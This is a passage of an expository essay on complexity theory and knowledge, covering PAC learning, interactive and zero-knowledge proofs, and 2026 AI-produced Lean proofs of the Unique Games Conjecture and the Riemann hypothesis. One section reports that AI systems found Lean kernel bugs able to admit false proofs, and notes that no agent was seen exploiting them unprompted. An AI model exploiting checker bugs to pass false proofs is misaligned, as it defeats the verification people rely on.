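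Kearns and Valiant contrast RSA with the one-time pad, in which Alice and Bob meet beforehand and share a long table of random bits. Eve cannot decode those messages however long she computes, because no short rule generates them and so her evidence is insufficient. With RSA, she lacks only the computing power to decode the messages.

Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest kinds of rule that can hide a code. They proved that a fast learning algorithm for logical formulas, finite automata (simple machines with a fixed number of internal states) or a simplified kind of neural network could be used to break RSA, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guesses. Aaronson's example is someone who has to infer the grammar of a language from random grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Children do learn languages, so either human grammars are easier to learn than the worst cases,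 or children are born with expectations that narrow the choice. Noam Chomsky argued that children must have innate expectations because they hear too little evidence to learn a language without them. Aaronson mentions that Ronald de Wolf has used PAC learning to make that argument precise.

P ≠ NP alone is not known to imply any of this. A good code has to be hard to break for typical keys and messages, but P ≠ NP guarantees only that some instances are hard. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) draws the same distinction between worst-case assumptions like P ≠ NP, which support hardness results for hypotheses of a fixed form, and the stronger average-case assumptions needed for results that cover every form. Oded Goldreich and colleagues proved in 1986 that some small circuits are unlearnable in any form if one-way functions exist, which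 are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Aaronson thinks there seem to be inherent reasons why nobody has proved such a result from NP-hardness, and cites work by Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao. The map example shows one difficulty. We can hide an NP-complete puzzle in a set of examples, but a learner who may answer in any form can often fit the examples without solving the puzzle.

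Some rules can be unlearnable even while others are learned with great success. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) calls the present situation "Optiland", in which AI and other advances bring most of the benefits of P = NP while cryptographic codes remain unbreakable.

### Whether this answers Hume and Goodman

Hume could object that the PAC model assumes the same distribution generates past and future cases, when he had asked what entitles us to believe anything of that kind. Aaronson claims only that the theorem describes an interesting class of situations in which induction works with high probability. He concedes three drawbacks. The simple bound covers only finite sets of hypotheses, though the VC dimension remedies this. The bound also doesn't help the learner find a hypothesis. The drawback he considers most serious is the assumption that the learner's future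 cases resemble its examples.

Because of this assumption, the model fits a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, or an employer who uses data on past employees to choose new ones. It does not fit Einstein, who made predictions about phenomena unlike any yet observed. Aaronson follows the physicist David Deutsch in holding that scientists look for explanations with "reach", which let us predict what would happen in entirely new circumstances, such as the sudden disappearance of the Sun. He considers finding a mathematical model of that kind of learning an outstanding open problem. Dana Angluin and others have made some progress with models in which learners choose their own experiments.

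Successful learning also depends on the choice of H. The calculation of the sample bound does not use the assumption that f belongs to H, so a hypothesis that fits 7,400 random examples is probably accurate even if the true rule is not in the set. But in that case, H may contain no hypothesis that fits. Including every rule in H would avoid this problem but leave the learner in Hume's predicament. The learner therefore needs a small set that contains something close to the truth, and the theorem does not explain how to choose one.

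The theorem also does not show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. It holds for any set of 2^100 rules, however bizarre, provided that the learner chose the set before seeing the data. We could number the rules and describe each by its number, but these descriptions would be short only in a language designed for those rules. Aaronson says that the theorem comes closer than one might have expected to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, if the razor favours shorter hypotheses. The theorem justifies choosing a small set of hypotheses in advance, whether or not they are simple.

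Goodman's emeralds are a harder case for the model because all our examples so far come from before 2030. If D generates only emeralds from before 2030, then "green" and "grue" agree on all of them, and both count as perfectly accurate under the theorem. If D also generates later emeralds, a random sample would soon include some and show which hypothesis is right, but nobody can collect such a sample today.

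Aaronson himself analyzes grue in terms of description length. A language with "grue" and "bleen" in place of "green" and "blue" might make our hypotheses ten times longer, or only a few words longer if its speakers define "green" once and then use it. Complexity theorists care whether the length grows polynomially or exponentially as learning problems get larger. Vocabulary has almost no influence on that, so Aaronson calls grue a "small-n effect". Growth can change only if one language can express things that another cannot, for example because only one allows nested expressions of any depth. Someone who had never heard of differential equations could use Newton's mechanics only by consulting enormous tables of solutions, and might find it no simpler than Ptolemy's astronomy. Lacking a mathematical tool is a more objective limitation than lacking a word.

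Vocabulary matters less for long hypotheses, but that does not make it easier to choose between two short ones. Aaronson grants that vocabulary could still matter if we use Occam's razor to predict the colour of emeralds after 2030, which was Goodman's question. He also thinks that "green" goes with the grain of the world and "grue" against it, because of a fact about the world that no analysis of language will reveal. He compares "grue" to a programming language that lacks multiplication but has a built-in function 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A sensible programmer would use this function once, to define multiplication, and never use it again. This reply does not depend on P versus NP, because it concerns the length of hypotheses, not the time it takes to find them.

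### Can a machine learn human behaviour from data?

Iris van Rooij, whose tractable cognition thesis uses hardness results to constrain psychological theories, has also applied such results to artificial intelligence. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they formally prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They conclude that any AI system built in the short run is at best a "decoy".

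"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under idealised conditions and can sample as many pairs of situations and human behaviours as needed. The engineer must find a program, no longer than some limit K, that responds to situations in a human-like way. The paper argues that this is intractable even if the program only has to do slightly better than random choice and the engineer only needs a modest probability of finding it.

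The proof starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be hard in 2022. Somebody provides random pairs (x, y), where y is a single bit, and promises that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of at most k symbols predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which. If Dr Ingenia's method worked, we could treat x as a situation and y as a behaviour, and apply the method. When a perfect program exists, the method finds one that beats the coin toss, and we can confirm this on fresh pairs. When none exists, it cannot. The method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem. (This does not make learning hard in every form on NP-hardness alone, because a program longer than k symbols might predict y in both cases.)

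Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the argument uses D for two different distributions. In the informal part of the argument, D is the distribution of human behaviour in various situations, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is much more structured than an arbitrary distribution of that kind. Human chess players' moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The proof therefore shows that no feasible method learns from every distribution, which computer scientists already accepted, and leaves open whether some method can learn from the human one.

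Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would also imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet researchers trained a neural network to do it in 2012. It would even imply that a computer cannot learn to tell dark images from bright ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, when a computer can quickly solve any formula with only two entries in each bracket.

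One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy answers that people have little working memory and would need pen and paper for this. If the data include their written steps, learning may become easy. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret one-time pad, nobody can learn to predict the result, but that failure is uninteresting. One could add that other people can't predict the encrypted message either, so a machine doesn't need to predict it to be human-like.

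A correct proof would also have to account for *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to favour some hypotheses over others. No method is best for every problem, but a method may suit a particular problem. Networks that look for the same pattern in every part of an image, for example, suit photographs. Perhaps no one will find a bias that suits human cognition, but Guerzhoy knows of no proof that finding one is impossible. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like cognition is learnable.

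Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper. The same year, van Rooij and Guest repeated the result in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* without discussing the objection. They stress that human cognition can handle an unlimited range of situations, and say that the resources needed to imitate it grow prohibitively as situations become more complex. This generality does not repair the proof, which requires people's responses to follow an arbitrary rule. People's responses depend on how they think, however varied the situations are.

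*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) offers a further argument to people who believe that human beings are entirely physical. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP. This argument works against someone who holds that no physical process could produce language in a feasible time, but less well against van Rooij and colleagues. Dr Ingenia has to match behaviour that already exists, whereas evolution had no such target. That makes Dr Ingenia's task harder, just as cutting a key for an existing lock is harder than making a lock and key together.

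## Can checking an answer give knowledge that searching could not?

Eve, the eavesdropper, may be unable to work out Alice's decoding exponent however many examples she collects. But if a stranger sends her an exponent, she can test it by encoding a few hundred numbers, raising each result to that power, and seeing whether the original numbers come back. She doesn't need to know who the stranger is or how they got it. If P ≠ NP, no fast method finds every solution that people can quickly check, but people can still learn those solutions from anyone who has them.

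### Learning from a source one does not trust

Philosophers who study *testimony*, or learning from what others tell us, mostly ask what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. Hume thought that a hearer needs evidence that speakers of that kind are usually right. Thomas Reid thought that people may trust one another unless they have a reason not to. On either view, the hearer's knowledge depends on the speaker being honest and well informed.

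A certificate lets people check an answer without trusting whoever found it. According to a famous story, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a lecture in 1903 without saying a word. He calculated 2^67 − 1 on a blackboard, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number. The search for these factors had taken "three years of Sundays", but the audience could check them by following one multiplication.

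Learning an answer by checking it does not seem to be a case of testimony, because the checker does not rely on the speaker's word. It is more like having someone point out a bird in a tree, which you then see for yourself. This is why a weak checker can learn from a much stronger source without trusting it. The checker still has to carry out the check correctly and understand why passing it settles the question.

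Checking works only for answers that have certificates. If a source reports that a formula has no satisfying assignment, the hearer may have nothing short to check. In the 1980s, complexity theorists discovered that a hearer who can ask the source questions can check many more kinds of answers.

### Asking questions

Aaronson illustrates this with Merlin, an all-powerful but untrustworthy wizard, who wants to convince King Arthur that two networks of 10,000 points differ in structure, meaning that renaming the points can't turn one into the other. Arthur secretly picks one of the networks, renames its points at random, and asks Merlin which one it was. If the networks differ, Merlin can always tell. If they are the same, Merlin can only guess, and his chance of guessing right 100 times in a row is 1 in 2^100. The test assumes that Merlin can't look into Arthur's study, so Arthur's confidence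 in a mathematical claim depends partly on a belief about the physical world.

Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a cleverer conversation that can convince Arthur that a formula has no satisfying assignment. For the formula "a or b", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression a + b − ab equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up its values over all four assignments therefore counts the satisfying ones, of which there are three.

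Merlin announces that the count is 3 and gives a formula, in terms of a, for the total over both values of b. The expression equals a when b is 0 and 1 when b is 1, so the correct formula is a + 1. Arthur checks that the formula's values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 3. He then picks a random number, say 5, and substitutes it for a. The number 5 is not a truth value, but the arithmetic still works. Merlin's formula gives 6, and Arthur confirms this by adding the expression's values at a = 5, which are 5 when b is 0 and 1 when b is 1.

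Suppose Merlin had claimed that the count was four. He would have needed a line whose two values add up to 4, such as 2a + 1. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, and this line meets the correct one at a = 0. At a = 5, Merlin's line gives 11 instead of 6, so Arthur discovers the lie.

For a longer formula, Arthur and Merlin multiply together one expression for each bracket. In each round, Arthur replaces one variable with a random number, and at the end he evaluates the whole expression once. With 100 variables and 400 brackets, Merlin sends curves instead of lines, and two different curves of this kind agree at no more than 400 points. If Arthur works with remainders after division by a prime larger than 2^100 and picks his random numbers from all of them, Merlin's chance of convincing him of a false count is at most about 3 in 10^26. Merlin's messages would fill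 about half a megabyte. If the count is zero, Arthur learns that the formula is unsatisfiable without seeing a list of 2^100 failed assignments.

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in PSPACE. His theorem is that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems whose yes answers a prover can establish through such a conversation. The prover has unlimited computing power, the checker has only polynomial time and random numbers, and no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the checker of a false yes answer. A weak Hex player could therefore learn from an untrusted expert which side wins from a given position on an n × n board, even though the answer probably has no short certificate. The theorem also implies that no such conversation with a single prover can settle problems outside PSPACE.

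However, the prover needs a great deal of computing power. For a formula with 100 variables, a prover that uses the obvious method adds up 2^100 terms in the first round of the conversation. The theorem shows what a verifier could learn if such a prover existed.

### Convincing without explaining

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a conversation that needs no wizard, only a prover who already has a certificate. Their problem is to colour the points of a network red, green and blue so that no edge, a line between two points, joins points of the same colour. Colouring a map is a special case. Suppose the network has 1,000 edges and the prover knows a proper colouring. Each round goes as follows:

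1. The prover swaps the three colours around at random, so that, for example, everything red becomes blue.
2. The prover puts the colour of each point in its own locked box and gives the checker all the boxes.
3. The checker chooses one edge.
4. The prover unlocks the two boxes at its ends, and the checker makes sure that they contain two different colours.

If no proper colouring exists, at least one edge fails, and the checker finds it with probability at least 1/1,000 in each round. A cheater therefore survives 10,000 rounds with probability at most 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. Another 20,000 rounds would reduce that probability to less than one in ten trillion.

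The checker learns nothing about the colouring. In each round, the two open boxes contain a random pair of different colours, which the checker could have written down without the prover's help. Because the colours change every time, the checker cannot piece the rounds together. Theorists call this a *zero-knowledge proof*. Online, encrypted messages replace the boxes, so the method relies on codes that the checker can't break. If P = NP, the checker could break those codes, but could also find a colouring without the prover.

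Because three-colouring is NP-complete, the method works for any theorem with a formal proof. In 2011, Aaronson imagined a mathematician who has proved the Riemann hypothesis and worries that others will steal the credit. The mathematician could translate the proof into a colouring and let the experts open boxes. They would become statistically certain that a proof existed, but would learn nothing else about it except an upper bound on its length.

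People can also check a proof without reading much of it. By the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), a computer can rewrite any formal proof in polynomial time so that any errors spread throughout the text. A checker can then become confident that the proof is valid by reading 10 or 20 randomly chosen bits.

### Is a check as good as a proof?

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used more than a thousand hours of computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), Thomas Tymoczko held that traditional proofs are convincing, formalizable and *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can look through the whole argument. The new proof was not surveyable, and people believed the theorem partly because they trusted the computer to work correctly. Tymoczko concluded that a kind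 of experiment had entered mathematics.

Tymoczko compared this to a story about Martian mathematicians and a genius named Simon, who proves many important theorems and then begins to justify new ones with the words "Simon says". The Martians accept these too. Their journals contain true theorems, but the Martians believe the new ones because of Simon's record.

Tyler Burge replied to this line of argument in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). Burge holds that people are entitled to accept an intelligible message that someone presents as true, unless they have reason to doubt it. Eyesight only gives access to the message, as it does to a proof on paper, and reading a proof does not turn it into an experiment. On this view, someone who relies on a computer's output can know a theorem *a priori*, that is, without evidence from the senses.

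Some checks rely on chance, which raises a separate difficulty. In a standard test for primes, a composite number passes each random trial with probability at most 1/4. The chance that it passes 50 trials is below 10^−30, far less than the chance of a mistake in a long published proof. Don Fallis argued in "The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof" (1997) that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to refuse such evidence, because every defect in it, such as a chance of error or reliance on machines, also occurs in proofs they accept.

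Kenny Easwaran's "Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability" (2009) identifies a difference that Fallis had missed. A proof is *transferable* if an expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps. If an author publishes the 50 numbers used in the trials, a reader can repeat the arithmetic but can't tell from the page whether the author chose them at random. A dishonest author with a composite number might have searched for 50 that let it pass. Mathematicians avoid having to trust one another's word, which explains why they treat random evidence differently from proofs even when it is very strong.

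Jeffrey Jackson objected that readers can run the test again with their own random numbers. This works for primes, but not for conversations with a prover who is no longer available. A record of the coloured boxes convinces nobody else, because a forger could choose the edges first and put correct colours only in those boxes. The checker gains knowledge but cannot pass on the evidence for it, so others must trust the checker as they would an ordinary witness.

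### Proofs that nobody had followed

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, one labels the points of a network, and a rule on each edge determines the label at one end from the label at the other. If some labelling obeys all the rules, one can easily find it by trying each label at one point and following the rules outwards. Roughly, the conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which nearly all the rules can hold together from those in which hardly any can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls it an iconic question in complexity theory.

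The result matters for the coherence theory of rational belief. Goemans and Williamson's method already guarantees 87.8% of the best possible coherence, and if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more.

The proof came with a certificate in Lean, but Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that, the day after its release, apparently nobody had understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "some alien craziness". She had never doubted the conjecture, though many colleagues had. The certificate gave her a far better reason to believe it but did not explain why it was true.

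The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November is an even more extreme case. It has 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. Alpöge and Claude had worked on the proof for months, but *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent program checked it in under 28 minutes.

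The day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file, and several independent programs had accepted it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude. According to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), this version proves exactly the same statements, and six checking programs accepted it.

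Anyone who relies on these checks relies on the checking programs. In 2026, AI systems became very good at finding bugs in Lean's *kernel*, the small program that every proof must pass. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that past bugs had allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Joachim Breitner therefore supervised Claude in writing a new checker, con-leche, together with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. de Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean's official kernel checks that proof, and that the proof assumes set theory is consistent.

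People trust the new checker because of the old one, which looks circular. But a false proof would get through only if the old kernel were wrong about con-leche and several other programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the same false proof. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* not having seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being told to. Mathematicians who follow a proof line by line also rely on their memory and assume that their axioms are consistent.

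The Lean proofs don't meet Easwaran's definition of transferability, because no expert can consider 17 million lines. Yet they achieve what Easwaran thinks mathematicians want from transferability, which is that nobody has to take Alpöge's or Claude's word for anything. Tymoczko's surveyability combined independence from the author with a grasp of the argument, and these proofs provide only the first.

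Different people therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true in different ways. Those who ran the checks know it much as Cole's audience knew the factors, except that a machine did the checking. Most others know it by testimony from the people who ran them. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, goes further and presumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is information to the contrary. This means trusting a claim because its source has an excellent record, and Aaronson's evidence for that record is that the companies have repeatedly backed their claims with Lean certificates.

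### What is missing without understanding

Nobody yet knows the Riemann hypothesis by following the proof from beginning to end. Alpöge, who had steered Claude towards the approach, released the proof with a promise to try to understand the argument and explain it. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for human readers reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses that it does not prove, and takes some steps from the Lean code.

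Someone can also understand the ideas in a proof without being certain that it is correct, and people who understand it less can provide that assurance by checking it. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, devised a proof so convoluted that he wasn't sure it was correct. Johan Commelin led a team that checked it in Lean and made only minor corrections. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team did so without fully understanding the proof.

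Aaronson describes knowledge as an ability to answer families of questions, which helps to explain what a certificate alone lacks. Someone who has only checked the Riemann proof can say whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who understood the proof could also answer many other questions, such as which steps would work in a related problem and which assumptions it needs. This is a good reason to keep studying the proof, but not a reason to deny that people who have checked it know the theorem, just as people can know that aspirin works without being able to explain why.

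A proof checker also cannot confirm that a formal statement means what people intended, so they have to check that themselves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts the code as a well-formed statement, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

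A mistake in stating a theorem can make it false, and then no one could prove it, so a proof is some evidence that the theorem was stated correctly. But a mistake can also make a theorem too easy to prove. If someone accidentally defines a kind of object that cannot exist, every claim about all such objects is true, and a checker will accept a proof of it.

A correct proof can also prove something other than the claimed theorem. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, the paper on Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, came with code only for a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code in these cases stated the main theorem. For someone who has heard only that a paper's "proof is checked in Lean", this mismatch is the kind of reason for doubt that defeats Burge's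 entitlement to believe.

Checking that a formal statement means what it should can take a lot of work. Another company, Axiom, has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of elaborate definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. The Riemann hypothesis is a much better case. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of it more than a year before the proof, so the statement could not have been adjusted to suit the proof. Experts had examined the statement, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

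### Answers without certificates

Checking helps only when there is something feasible to check. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied ways to colour whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers of one colour satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, and a list of 7,824 colours proves it. It becomes impossible at 7,825, and the computer's proof that the corresponding SAT formula has no solution filled about 200 terabytes.

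Someone may yet find a much shorter refutation. But no known method provides short certificates for all unsatisfiable formulas, and if NP ≠ coNP, none exists. Lund and colleagues' interactive proof would avoid the need for a short certificate, but its prover must count satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as solving SAT. So a source that is somewhat better than we are at searching can show us any solution it finds, but if it searches exhaustively and finds none, we may have to repeat the search or trust the source.

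## Do limits on ever larger problems bind finite people?

Heule, Kullmann and Marek showed that the whole numbers up to 7,825 cannot be coloured in the way they required. This settles a single question, which a program that prints "no" answers instantly. P ≠ NP cannot explain why the answer was so hard to get, because P ≠ NP concerns how running time grows as questions get longer without limit, and this question has a fixed length. People never face an endless family of questions either, since everything anyone will ever ask would fit on a finite list.

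This suggests an objection to every argument that draws limits on knowledge from P versus NP:

1. People will only ever face finitely many questions, each of bounded length.
2. For any finite set of questions there is a fast program, which stores the answers and prints the right one.
3. If there is a fast program for a set of questions, computational hardness does not stop people from knowing the answers.
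4. So computational hardness does not stop people from knowing the answer to anything they will ever ask.

The objection is right that P ≠ NP does not imply that any particular truth is unknowable, or even hard to find out. Suppose the best algorithm for SAT took n^(log log log n) steps, with logarithms to base 2. The exponent grows without limit, so no fixed power of n bounds the number of steps, and P ≠ NP would be true. But the exponent does not pass 3 until n passes 2^256, or about 10^77. On every formula anyone could write down, the algorithm would take at most n³ steps.

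Defenders of the link between hardness and knowledge argue that the existence of a fast program is not enough for anyone to know the answer. A program can simply print the factors of 1591, for example, but somebody has to find those factors before writing it.

The table of answers may also be impossible to build. There are about 10^1576 different 3-SAT formulas with 100 variables and 400 brackets, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Checking all of the roughly 10^30 assignments for whichever formula came up would take far less work than compiling the table. A table of only the formulas that people will ask about might fit on a disk, but someone would have to predict those formulas and solve them first.

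The argument therefore applies two standards to people. It limits them to finitely many questions because of what they can do in practice, but gives them a table they could have only in principle. Anyone who could have any finite table could also carry out any finite search, and would not need the table.

Aaronson draws the opposite lesson from lookup tables. Two people would never exchange more than about 10^20 bits before one of them had enough evidence to judge whether the other was conscious. A finite table could therefore list every possible conversation up to that length, with the reply a person would give next, and a computer using it would pass Turing's test of whether a machine can converse like a human. So computability theory cannot show that machines must fail the test. But the table would need something like 2^(10^20) entries. Aaronson thinks the question worth asking is whether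 a machine could pass with a reasonable amount of time and memory, which is a matter for complexity theory.

Mathematicians have also proved limits on particular finite sets of questions. "Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic" (2002), by Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer, concerns a simple formal language for describing whole numbers and finite sets of them. An algorithm can decide whether any statement in this language is true, but the paper proves that a circuit that is right about every statement of up to 610 symbols needs at least 10^125 logic gates. Such a circuit would not fit into the known universe even if each gate were the size of a proton. The theorem also applies to a table of answers, because any table can be built as a circuit.

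So some finite sets of short questions have no program that people could use. The theorem does not show that any single statement is too hard to decide, since it limits only devices that are right about all of the statements. The language is also much harder to decide than SAT, and a proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself give a number like 10^125 for SAT formulas of any particular size.

### Why theorists draw the line at polynomial time

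Complexity theorists connect growth rates to what people can do through the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, which says that the feasibly solvable problems are those solvable in polynomial time. In 1965 Jack Edmonds, one of the thesis's namesakes, was working on how to pair up as many points of a network as possible, as one might pair up people who are willing to work together. Trying every pairing takes a finite number of steps, but that number grows exponentially with the size of the network. Edmonds found a method whose number of steps grows as a power of the size, and argued that in practice the difference between these two kinds of growth often matters more than the difference between finite and infinite.

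One defence of the thesis is that polynomial time does not depend on the design of the computer. A Turing machine with one tape needs about n² steps to check whether a string of length n reads the same backwards, because it has to move back and forth between the two ends. A machine with two tapes needs only about n. So whether a problem takes linear time depends partly on the machine, but both machines solve this one in polynomial time.

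Polynomial time is also closed under composition, which matters because a feasible program that calls another feasible program ought to be feasible too. A stricter limit, such as n², lacks this property, since a program that takes n² steps can pass n² symbols to another such program, which then takes n⁴ steps.

The most important defence is that polynomial-time algorithms have usually turned out to be usable in practice, or to have usable successors. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena's test for primes originally took about n^12 steps on a number with n digits, and other mathematicians soon reduced this to about n^6.

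The thesis has obvious counterexamples, and Aaronson gives two. An algorithm that takes n^10000 steps is polynomial, but at n = 2 it takes 2^10000 steps, a number with 3,011 digits. An algorithm that takes 1.00000001^n steps is exponential, but when n is one billion it takes only about 22,000 steps, or 22 nanoseconds at a trillion steps a second. The exponential algorithm becomes the slower of the two only after n passes about 31 trillion, where each would take a number of steps with 135,000 digits.

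Closure under composition produces the first counterexample. Chaining two programs that take n² steps gives n⁴, chaining three gives n⁸, and chaining fourteen gives n^16384. Anyone who defends the thesis by arguing that composition preserves feasibility has to accept that n^16384 is feasible.

Aaronson argues that enormous constants or exponents could make any asymptotic claim irrelevant, but that in practice this happens rarely enough to treat such claims as "having explanatory force until proven otherwise". He therefore defends using results about n × n chess to explain why nobody plays perfectly on an ordinary board, even though perfect play there can be computed in a fixed number of steps.

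Aaronson also admits that the record itself needs explaining, both why we so rarely meet algorithms that take n^10000 steps and how a finite number of observations can support a claim about what happens as n grows without limit. Part of the explanation may be selection, since people publish the algorithms they find, and one that needed n^10000 steps might be too complicated for anyone to have found. The record already has exceptions. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that a computer can test in about n³ steps whether a network contains a given smaller pattern, but the constant in front of n³ is so large that nobody can run their method.

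In physics, as Aaronson notes, n particles of gas will eventually gather in one corner of a box, but only after a time that grows exponentially with n. Nobody rejects this explanation of why gas stays spread out just because every real box contains finitely many particles. But physicists can also calculate the odds for each n. For example, the chance that 100 particles are all in the left half of the box at a given moment is one in 2^100. P ≠ NP gives no such figure for any n. It implies only that every polynomial bound eventually fails, and something else has to connect "eventually" with the problem sizes that people meet.

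### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026, goes back to Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi in 1999. It states:

There is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables in O(2^(εn)) time.

The O allows for any constant factor. The hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP because it requires truly exponential time, not just more than polynomial time. Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm that refutes ETH on 16 October, with no human input and in 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) of output. OpenAI published its own refutation on 26 October, along with results in mathematics and physics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls these manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts still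 have to turn into understanding.

As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, state the result, both algorithms run in time

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The exponent is n multiplied by log log n / √log n, a fraction that shrinks towards zero. Under ETH, no such fraction could shrink below some fixed ε. But this one shrinks very slowly. If the constant hidden in the O were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the fraction would be slightly more than 1 at n = 100, so the bound would be worse than exhaustive search. The exponent would fall below that of the 1985 algorithm, about 0.69n, only when n reached roughly 2^86.

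The real constants are much larger. According to Szeider, the faster of two versions of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search below 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. By Szeider's calculation, the slower version, which OpenAI presents in the body of its paper, simply tries every assignment unless a formula has at least 2^(10^10) variables.

An algorithm can also stop being an exhaustive search long before it beats the best methods already known. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated the sizes at which the new algorithms would overtake those methods at counting satisfying assignments, and then improved Anthropic's algorithm to bring them down:

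| Algorithm | Type of formula | Size at which it would start to win |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, faster version | As many clauses as variables | About 2^(4.4 × 10^10) clauses |
| Anthropic, as published | As many clauses as variables | About 2^33858 clauses |
| Anthropic, with Majdoddin's improvements | As many clauses as variables | About 2^420 clauses |
| Anthropic, as published | Any 3-SAT formula | About 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables |
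| Anthropic, with Majdoddin's improvements | Any 3-SAT formula | About 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |

Even 2^420 is about 10^126, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The number is so large because of how Anthropic's algorithm works. It turns the formula into a network of nodes, each with a table of numbers, and merges groups of nodes level by level. Each extra level multiplies the exponent by about 0.71 but squares the number of nodes. Ten extra levels would reduce the exponent to 1/32 of its value, but a network of 10 nodes would grow to 10^1024. Majdoddin proved that no algorithm of this general design can gain on arbitrary 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, whatever constants it uses.

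Although neither algorithm helps anyone solve an actual formula, the refutation did change what theorists know. Brunner and colleagues estimate that hundreds if not thousands of published lower bounds assumed ETH. They show that many of these survive in a slightly weaker form under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990:

For every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) time.

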